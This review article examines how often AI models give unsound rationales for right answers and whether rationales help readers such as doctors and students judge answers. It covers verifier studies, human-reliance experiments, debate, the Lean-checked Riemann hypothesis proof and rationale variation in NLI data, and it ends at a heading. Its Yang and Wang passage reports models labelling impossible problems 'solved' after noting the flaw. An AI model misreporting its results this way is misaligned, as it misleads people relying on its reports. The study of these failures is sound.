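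To find good training examples without human graders, Kawabata and Sugawara had Llama-2 compare its own rationales in a knockout tournament. Verifiers trained on the winners chose the valid solution 39 percent of the time on StrategyQA, up from 30 percent, and 53 percent on a set of science questions, up from 39. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The tournament tended to favour longer rationales, so more rounds would not necessarily have selected better ones.

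*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, January 2026) reports similarly high rates, with flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of right answers. The study covered 10,734 rationales by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Advani's illustration, a model asked for 15 percent of 80 gets the right answer, 12, through two errors that cancel. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16.

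| Question set | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| Average of the three sets | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

These percentages depend on how Advani defined a flaw. Judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong, and a rationale counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A two-step rationale with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed. A five-step rationale with one completely wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and passes, even if the whole answer depends on that step. Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms.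 Measuring that balance requires independent labels of which rationales are flawed, and the paper's method section doesn't mention any.

The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which decided by majority vote. Their agreement with one another on 500 steps had a kappa of 0.657, but models that make similar mistakes can agree on a wrong verdict.

The average rate of flawed rationales was slightly higher on GSM8K than on ARC, which raises further doubts about the results. ARC questions are multiple-choice, so a bad argument can easily lead to the right option, whereas a wrong calculation on GSM8K rarely gives the right number. Many of the GSM8K flaws may have been too small to affect the answer, or the judges may have seen flaws where there were none. The percentages also combine ordinary prompting with the experiment's other conditions, which produced about three-quarters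 of the rationales and in which the prompt supplied reference facts or told the model to criticise or verify its own steps. Advani gives good reason to think that small models often write faulty steps before reaching right answers, but the figure of 50 to 69 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often their arguments fail.

### Stronger models

Human grading of stronger models gives lower rates, which vary widely between models. Dekoninck and colleagues took competition problems with a definite final answer and had their judges grade the proofs that accompanied right answers. OpenAI's o3 gave a right answer with a valid proof 59.5 percent of the time, and about three in ten of its right answers lacked a valid proof. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8 percent, although the two models gave right answers about equally often. The more than 1,700 failed proofs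 across the corpus contained only 114 statements that the model could not solve the problem.

When a problem states the theorem to prove, the conclusion is already right, so a failed proof is a wrong rationale for a right answer. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts passed 86.4 percent of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 76.8 percent of GPT-5 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs passed on every differential equations problem, where proofs often follow a standard method, but on only 27.3 percent of combinatorics problems, where a proof may require inventing a new object.

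Yeadon and colleagues collected their physics solutions from more recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions were hard, and the researchers had removed those that a model could answer by recall alone. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a false step. In 8 of these, the error was in an approach the model abandoned or a step it later repaired. In 7 it was in a side remark, and in another 7 it was a calculation error too small to change the conclusion. Only 2 solutions, about 1 percent, reached the right answer through an argument that did not support it.

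One of those two concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its rationale was that the amplitude decreases, and amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

All 24 solutions are unsound under a strict definition of soundness, which requires every statement to be true. Only 2 of them would worry a reader who wants to know whether the argument establishes the answer. The rate of wrong rationales is therefore 16 percent or 1 percent, depending on the definition. Both rates could be somewhat low, because the people and models that labelled the solutions had access to the right answers and may have been less critical of solutions that reached them.

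Medical evidence from 2026 is less reassuring, but it mostly concerns smaller models. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters answered questions from Spain's residency exam and gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A judge model compared these reasons with physicians' published commentaries, accepting a different reason if it was clinically correct and sufficient. In 13 percent (Gemma-3-27B) to 38 percent (Qwen3-8B) of their right answers, the models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. They were about as confident in these answers as in the others.

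In one case, MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer as the most likely cause of a patient's newly clubbed fingertips. It ruled out pulmonary fibrosis because that disease "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", but fibrosis is a classic cause. The physician had ruled it out because it doesn't produce clubbing so suddenly. A student who learned the model's reason could miss fibrosis in a later patient with clubbing.

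No physician checked the judge's grades, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues show that the judge made mistakes. One option stated that heavy protein loss was unlikely in a patient with failing kidneys. Gemma rejected the option because such loss is likely. The physician gave the same reason, but the judge marked Gemma's rationale wrong. Such errors inflate the rates for all four models.

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, mentions a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95 percent of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68 percent of its rationales. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis and reasoning scores over 3,033 responses by ten models, and concludes that the two are tightly connected. These results are compatible, because a correlation shows that better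 diagnoses tend to come with better reasoning, not how many good diagnoses come with a false step.

### Wrong reasoning in the form of a good explanation

If unsound rationales looked incomplete or contradicted themselves, they would be easier to catch. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested this with 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. Each had two versions, one of which contained a red herring: a passage, typically of 37 words, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses using a reference solution. These are the results when the prompt requested an explanation:

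| Share of responses | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Contains an explanation | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 0.859 | 0.846 |

The red herring reduced the number of right answers by about a fifth, but the models gave explanations as often as before, and their answers followed from those explanations almost as often. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy by about as much as it did for the others. A reader who checks only that an explanation is present, complete and consistent with the answer would therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy. These results don't show how often readers notice the flaws themselves.

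Most of these failures are wrong answers with wrong reasoning. The share of right answers exceeded the share of responses with matching reasoning by only about 4 percentage points without the red herring and 3 with it. Missing explanations may account for even that gap, because Akimitsu counted them as incorrect reasoning and about 7 percent of responses gave no explanation. The judge also had the right answer, so its marks for reasoning may partly depend on its marks for answers, as happened with the physics judges. Akimitsu concludes that the models faithfully report a line of reasoning that the red herring has diverted. The experiment cannot establish this, since an answer can follow from an explanation that the model did not use to reach it.

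A rationale can also be better than the answer it accompanies. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems that were physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still labelled the original one "solved". Software that read only the label would have missed the flaw.

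### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In mathematics, a rationale can justify an answer even if nobody trusts the model that wrote it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, and it implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge released a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

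In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs against fixed rules of inference, so the author's reputation, fluency and confidence make no difference to the result. To prove that 91 is not prime, an author could supply the factors 7 and 13, and Lean would confirm the multiplication. It would reject "7 × 13 = 81" and any attempted proof that numbers ending in 1 are never prime.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

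- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement well before the proof existed.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
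- Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third grounds address a proof checker's main weakness, which is that it would accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. It helps that the statement came from people other than the proof's author.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes his separate checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so there was no extra assumption hidden in the code. A second, independently written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

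These checks justify the result even if nobody can say how Claude found the proof, or if Claude's account of its search is incomplete or invented. The proof doesn't have to be readable either. The Lean proof had already established the result by 22 November, when Rubinstein's 265-page draft of a guide in ordinary mathematical language still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Readers still have to trust the checking programs, the axioms and the formal statement, but they can examine all of these without consulting the author.

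### Questions that no proof checker can settle

Few everyday questions allow this kind of check, because someone must first state the question exactly. That is easy for "Is 91 prime?" and hard for "Is this applicant a good risk?" Even carefully written expert questions can have faulty official answers. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and judged the official answer to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective.

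The larger obstacle is that a proof checker does not test whether an argument's assumptions are true. Lean would accept a proof that, if numbers ending in 1 are never prime, then 91 is not prime. This does no harm in arithmetic, because removing the "if" from that proof would require proving the rule from the axioms, and the rule is false. But doctors know from observing patients, not from axioms, that pulmonary fibrosis causes clubbed fingertips, so a formal argument would have to assume this. A proof checker would also accept MedGemma's opposite assumption, and only someone who knows the medical evidence could tell that it is false.

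## Do rationales help people judge answers?

A doctor reading a model's diagnosis can judge it only from the answer, the rationale and what they already know about the disease. Experiments with readers in this position measure how often they reach the right answer, how much they trust the model, and whether they trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. A rationale can improve any one of these without improving the others.

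Suppose a model is right with probability p, and its readers accept a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The share of answers they judge correctly is:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

A merely persuasive rationale raises the rates at which readers accept right answers (a) and wrong answers (b) by the same amount, d. This changes readers' accuracy by d(2p − 1), where p is the share of the model's answers that are right. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, accuracy rises by 0.6d, although readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, accuracy stays the same. The difference a − b is therefore a better measure than accuracy of whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones.

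### An early measure of usefulness

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called a rationale useful if that answer was wrong before people read the rationale and right afterwards, and not useful if the answer was wrong afterwards. If the answer was right both times, they classed the rationale as "unsure", because people may not have needed it.

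Only 18 percent of the rationales for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions were useful, and 15 percent of those for elementary science questions. Another 35 and 55 percent, respectively, were "not useful", but this category combines people whom the rationale misled with people who were already wrong before seeing it. The models, GPT-3 and two versions of T5, were weak, with accuracies between 56 and 67 percent. Higher accuracy did not bring more useful rationales. On StrategyQA, 20 percent of GPT-3's rationales were useful, compared with 15 percent of T5-Large's, although T5-Large answered more questions correctly.

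Joshi and colleagues also had people rate the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties. No one or two properties were enough to predict whether a rationale was useful. Rationales were somewhat more likely to be useful if they had six of them: good grammar, true statements, new information, no repetition, a contrast between the possible answers, and content that gave away the answer. It mattered little whether a rationale supported the model's own answer, which could be wrong, or included irrelevant made-up details.

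A rationale could help people answer correctly even when its main point was false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888 instead of 1899. Anyone who believed both dates would still correctly answer "yes".

### Logic questions, puzzles and scans

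Recent models write much better rationales, and in some experiments these clearly helped people judge answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model answered six questions correctly and four incorrectly. Students who saw only the model's answers chose correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while those who also saw its rationales reached 72.5 percent, above the model's own 60 percent. The students who saw rationales accepted more of the model's right answers (89 percent, compared with 62.5) and found the correct option more often when the model was wrong (47.5 percent, compared with 27.5). Each group had only 20 students, but the difference in accuracy is large.

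The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the influential parts of the image. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, but adding the explanation left it about the same, at 48.8 percent. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer, and 3.81 after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal rationale suits a verbal question because readers can compare it directly with the text. The two tasks also used different models, so this remains a guess.

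Experts may be better able to check a rationale. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

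Part of the 7.2 points probably came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote step-by-step rationales and in 75 percent when it did not. The rationales still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this, but the advantage was not significant in cases where every version of GPT-4's advice was equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the rationales helped radiologists catch errors, but the rationales did more to persuade radiologists to accept right diagnoses than to help them reject wrong ones. Radiologists followed about 30 percent of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step rationales, and 25 to 31 percent of those with little or no explanation.

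### Studies in which readers accepted more errors

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a response from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of the five versions of the experiment had 25 participants, who each judged four right and four wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1.

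| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
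| Palod and colleagues | Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The negative differences arise because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more believable than the right ones. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant.

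In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as two-sided arguments did. The traces increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results don't support the researchers' claim that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell the difference. The one-sided argument did increase acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four judgments in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

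The study gives better evidence about what readers take a rationale to be. In 83 percent of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace, which is the text DeepSeek-R1 generated before answering. Yet the argument could not have contributed to the answer, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered.

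### Why a wrong rationale can be worse than a bare wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly says that 91 is prime. Someone who sees only this answer has no particular reason to believe it and may try a few divisors. If the model adds, "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime," a reader who checks the three divisions will find that they are correct. The rationale makes the check look complete and gives no hint that it left out 7, which divides 91.

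Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said in 65 percent of cases that they would probably ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, that figure fell to 28 percent, and people's confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

Omissions like the missing 7 are also the hardest flaws to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's moral judgment of a scenario with a picture, along with a rationale that was either clean or contained one deliberate flaw. When asked whether the rationale contained a factual or logical error, 69 percent said yes if it contradicted itself and 66 percent if it invented a detail, but only 39 percent if it left out an important step. About 16 percent reported an error in the clean rationales, so some of the apparent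 detections were probably guesses. The question prompted people to look for errors, which they may not do in ordinary use.

Phrases such as "without doubt" also lowered the odds of people reporting an error by almost 40 percent compared with a neutral tone, but had no measurable effect on their trust in the model. Park and colleagues conclude that trust depends mainly on whether people agree with the verdict, and trust and agreement were highly correlated (0.82). But readers also responded to the flaws they noticed. Those who reported an error tended to trust the model less, and average trust fell from 3.2 out of 7 for clean rationales to 2.2 for those with invented details.

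A rationale can also lead people to give too little weight to information that only they have. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict hiring decisions with advice from an AI. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw each candidate's rating for personality fit, the most important factor, and knew that the AI did not have it. They made their own prediction before seeing the advice, but their final answers still agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when they did not see its reasoning and about 81.5 percent when they did.

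The personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 points for participants who saw no reasoning, by 16.2 for those who saw a brief version and by 15.0 for those who saw a long one. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to excessive trust. The gains may also be smaller partly because the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, which left less room for improvement. The increased agreement with an AI that lacked the main factor is more direct evidence of excessive trust.

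### Contradictions and sources

Readers may catch a wrong rationale if it contradicts itself. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen naturally, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. Highlighting contradictions can't help readers catch a wrong rationale that is consistent. Akimitsu's red herrings, for instance, made models' economics answers much less accurate but hardly less consistent with the reasoning shown.

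Sources helped people more than explanations did in the same experiment. Links without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of that reduction. Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a link. People gave the right answer 60 percent of the time when they opened one and 49 percent when they did not, although those who clicked may already have been more careful. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so invented or irrelevant citations would not offer the same protection against wrong answers.

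### Arguments for competing answers

Another remedy is to show readers a rationale for each possible answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known topics in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time, went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

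The debate group started unusually low, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return to normal. Two other groups that read debates started at about 50 percent and improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debate with other people did not help. Across two of the groups, judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judgments.

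*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for claims about COVID-19. The correlation between people's final judgments and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after advice from one side. The comparison favours debate because a debate always includes someone arguing for the truth, while the single adviser was again wrong half the time. Debate could have a much smaller advantage over a model that is usually right.

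Arguments for and against an answer can also blur the distinction between right and wrong answers, even when readers already make it well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions from 1 to 5, accompanied by GPT-4o's arguments for the answer, against it, or both. They compared these ratings with earlier ones from other people who saw no arguments. On questions about social situations, right answers scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, but only 0.97 points higher with arguments on both sides. On general commonsense questions, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.46.

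One of these questions asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, but GPT-4o argued against it because many people share one. Some bedrooms are shared, but that's a poor reason to doubt the answer. Rationales that only supported an answer didn't help either, because they raised the ratings of wrong answers and, surprisingly, lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people wonder whether it is obvious.

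Two-sided arguments seemed to help participants in the debates and the exam study, but not the people judging bedrooms. This may be because the people judging bedrooms already knew a good deal about them, whereas the others began close to chance. Two-sided arguments are probably most useful when one side can offer something readers can check. For example, if one side argues that 91 is prime because it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, readers can check the other side's reply that 7 × 13 = 91.

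### Judging rationales by what readers can do with them

In a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge models' explanations by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They propose comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, on measures including accuracy, workload, calibration and the number of harmful overrides. They also suggest that models in medicine should present the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They have not tested these proposals.

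Spitzer and colleagues tested a format similar to the proposed one. GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the list did not do significantly better than those without AI, and when its first suggestion was wrong, they followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases. Unlike the proposed format, the list did not give evidence against each diagnosis, and it may have made the radiologists less likely to think of others.

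Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is too strict for arguments that readers can check, such as "7 × 13 = 91", which only need to be sound. But actionability does not guarantee soundness. The rationale about Al Capone gave false dates but led people to the right answer, so a test based only on their decisions would count it as a success.

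Such a test can also favour rationales that make people defer to the model. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A rationale that persuaded the radiologists to accept every GPT-4 diagnosis would have raised their accuracy, even though they would also have accepted every wrong diagnosis.

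## Why can one answer have several valid rationales, and when is a rationale ambiguous?

Trial division shows that 91 is not prime, because dividing it by 7 gives exactly 13. Someone else may notice that 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3). Both rationales are valid and give the factors 7 and 13, but a valid rationale doesn't have to name a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime.

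Multiplicity, where one answer has several valid rationales, is common because an answer usually contains much less information than the facts that establish it. For example, many facts show that 91 is not prime, and a rationale needs only one of them. People also leave out what they expect the reader to know, so two people with the same complete argument in mind may write down different parts of it.

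None of these three rationales is ambiguous, because each supports only "no". An ambiguous rationale leaves open which answer it supports. For example, "91 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5" is true, but the same is true of 97, which is prime. A reader who saw this rationale without the answer could not tell whether the writer had concluded "yes" or "no".

### Ambiguity, weak support and error

A rationale can fail to establish an answer without being ambiguous. Here are five that someone might give for the answer "no":

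| Rationale | True? | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 13 = 91 | Yes | "No", conclusively |
| 91 = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) | Yes | "No", conclusively |
| Only one whole number from 90 to 100 is prime | Yes | "No", but weakly |
| 91 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5 | Yes | Either |
| 91 is divisible by 3 | No | "No", conclusively if it were true |

The third rationale clearly favours "no", since 10 of the 11 numbers are not prime, but 91 could have been the one prime. The last rationale is wrong, but it is clear which answer it is meant to support.

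Ambiguity and weak support differ in degree, and any numerical measure of ambiguity has to account for that. Of the 26 positive whole numbers below 100 that are odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, 22 are prime. A reader who knew only that 91 is one of these numbers should therefore lean towards "yes", the wrong answer. Ambiguity also depends on what the reader knows. Every non-prime number from 4 to 120 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so a reader who knows this has only 7 left to check after reading the fourth rationale. Adding "but 7 × 13 = 91" to the rationale removes the ambiguity.

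Sometimes a rationale is clear but the question it answers is ambiguous. For example, someone who reads the number in "Is 91 prime?" as base twelve can give a clear rationale for "yes", because 91 in base twelve is 9 × 12 + 1 = 109, which is prime.

Less contrived examples come from natural language inference. In this task, people read a premise, assume it is true, and label a hypothesis as true (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) recruited 48 English speakers to label 122 pairs of sentences and explain their labels. The resulting data set, LIVENLI, has at least ten explanations for each pair.

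In one pair, the premise says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis says that Stephanopoulos has a very large pundit following because of this stance. Some people considered whether his following was very large, and others considered whether his stance on air strikes was the reason for it. Entailment received 40 percent of the weight in their labels, and neutral and contradiction received 30 percent each. Jiang and colleagues found that people addressed different questions in 28 of the 122 pairs. A better rationale for either reading would not settle the disagreement, because people first have to agree on the question.

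People can disagree in this way without doubting their own answers. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that 83 percent of responses chose a single label although the instructions allowed several, so most people evidently had a definite answer in mind.

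*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an ambiguous rationale from LIVENLI. The premise says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis says that the hunches weren't realistic. One person chose neutral because the text gave no information about how plausible the hunches were. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both relied on the absence of information in the text, which strictly supports only neutral, so the second person may have made a mistake. Their rationale is ambiguous because a reader couldn't reliably infer the chosen label from it alone.

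A rationale can also clearly support an answer other than the one it accompanies. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about a site where a Roman temple to Jupiter had stood before the church of Saint-Etienne. GPT-3 labelled the claim that the church had a temple and performed rituals as a contradiction, then explained that this "may or may not have been true", which is a reason to label the claim neutral. One of the researchers judged GPT-3's explanations for 35 pairs of premise and claim and found that about 80 percent supported their labels, with 68 percent for contradictions and 88 percent for the other labels.

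Human explanations also contained plain errors. In six LIVENLI responses, the explanation showed that the person had misread the sentences, and all six labels differed from the ones other people gave the same pair. Without the explanations, these labels would have looked like genuine differences of interpretation.

### How often people give different reasons for the same answer

When people agree on a label, their reasons often differ. *LITEX* (2025) examines 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, a collection in which three people explained each label. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight types. The first six rely on the text, and the last two on knowledge of the world:

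- Coreference: whether the two sentences refer to the same person or thing.
- Syntactic: a change in sentence structure that preserves the meaning.
- Semantic: related meanings of words, such as synonyms and opposites.
- Pragmatic: something the text implies without stating it.
- Absence of mention: information in the hypothesis that the premise doesn't give.
- Logical structure conflict: a logical constraint, such as two properties that exclude each other.
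- Factual knowledge: familiar facts, for example that fire is hot.
- Inferential knowledge: social norms and typical causes, for example that wearing white to a funeral is inappropriate.

The explanations for 613 of the 1,002 pairs, or 61 percent, included more than one type. The rate was 78 percent for entailment, 57 percent for contradiction and 48 percent for neutral.

In one case, two people agreed on the label and highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but gave different reasons, which the highlights alone could not have shown. One explained that people don't typically wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. Neither reason is conclusive, since people do wear sweatshirts over tank tops and Alaska has warm days, so different rationales for an answer can all be weak.

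Explanations of different types can give the same reason. *LITEX* classes "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as a logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" as semantic, though many readers would say they make the same point. Two explanations of the same type can also rely on different facts about the world.

#### Why LIVENLI's rate is so much lower

Jiang and colleagues found that in 16 of LIVENLI's 122 pairs, about 13 percent, people gave the same label for very different reasons. In one pair, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two people chose contradiction, one because the speaker was complaining about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third person chose neutral because the speaker might dislike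 the summer heat too, which is a good objection to both arguments.

The rates of 61 and 13 percent are not directly comparable, because the two studies differed in several ways:

- *LITEX* counted differences between its eight types. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.
- The people who wrote explanations for e-SNLI received a label and had to justify it. In LIVENLI, people explained labels they had chosen themselves.
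- The e-SNLI sentences describe simple visual scenes. LIVENLI has more varied sentences, and Jiang and colleagues chose 110 of its 122 pairs for earlier analysis of disagreement about the label, which left fewer explanations per label to compare.
- The *LITEX* researchers split long explanations that seemed to contain several inferences, so one person's explanation could count as two types. This added only 102 explanations, so it can account for at most 102 of the 613 pairs.

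The counting rule probably explains much of the gap. Hong and colleagues applied the eight types to 115 LIVENLI pairs labelled by the same four people. For the roughly 25 pairs on which all four agreed on the label, two explanations of the same pair shared a type 62 percent of the time on average, so at least 38 percent of these pairs must have drawn more than one type. The group is small, but that figure is nearly three times the 13 percent that Jiang and colleagues found with their own criterion.

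Personal habit seems to influence which reasons people give. One of the four people relied on inferential knowledge in 54 percent of explanations and another in only 16 percent, although they had read the same sentences. Hong and colleagues also found that people who chose the same label often gave different types of reason, though those who gave the same type usually agreed on the label. That agreement is partly built into the types, since a reason based on missing information nearly always goes with the neutral label.

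#### The same person, with different evidence

Even one person may support the same answer in different ways. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people label each of 225 hypotheses twice, first with a written premise and later with the photograph it described. The pattern of disagreement among the five people changed for 170 of the hypotheses, and for these the researchers compared each person's two explanations, making 850 pairs. In 391 pairs, the person kept the same label, giving a similar rationale in 234 and a different one in 157 (40 percent).

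Some change was to be expected, because the photograph showed details that the text did not mention. The rate may have been different for the 55 hypotheses that the researchers left out of this comparison. But the result illustrates one way an answer can have several valid rationales. When the text and the photograph each give a good reason for the same label, someone who has seen both can cite either.

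### Different wording and different reasons in models

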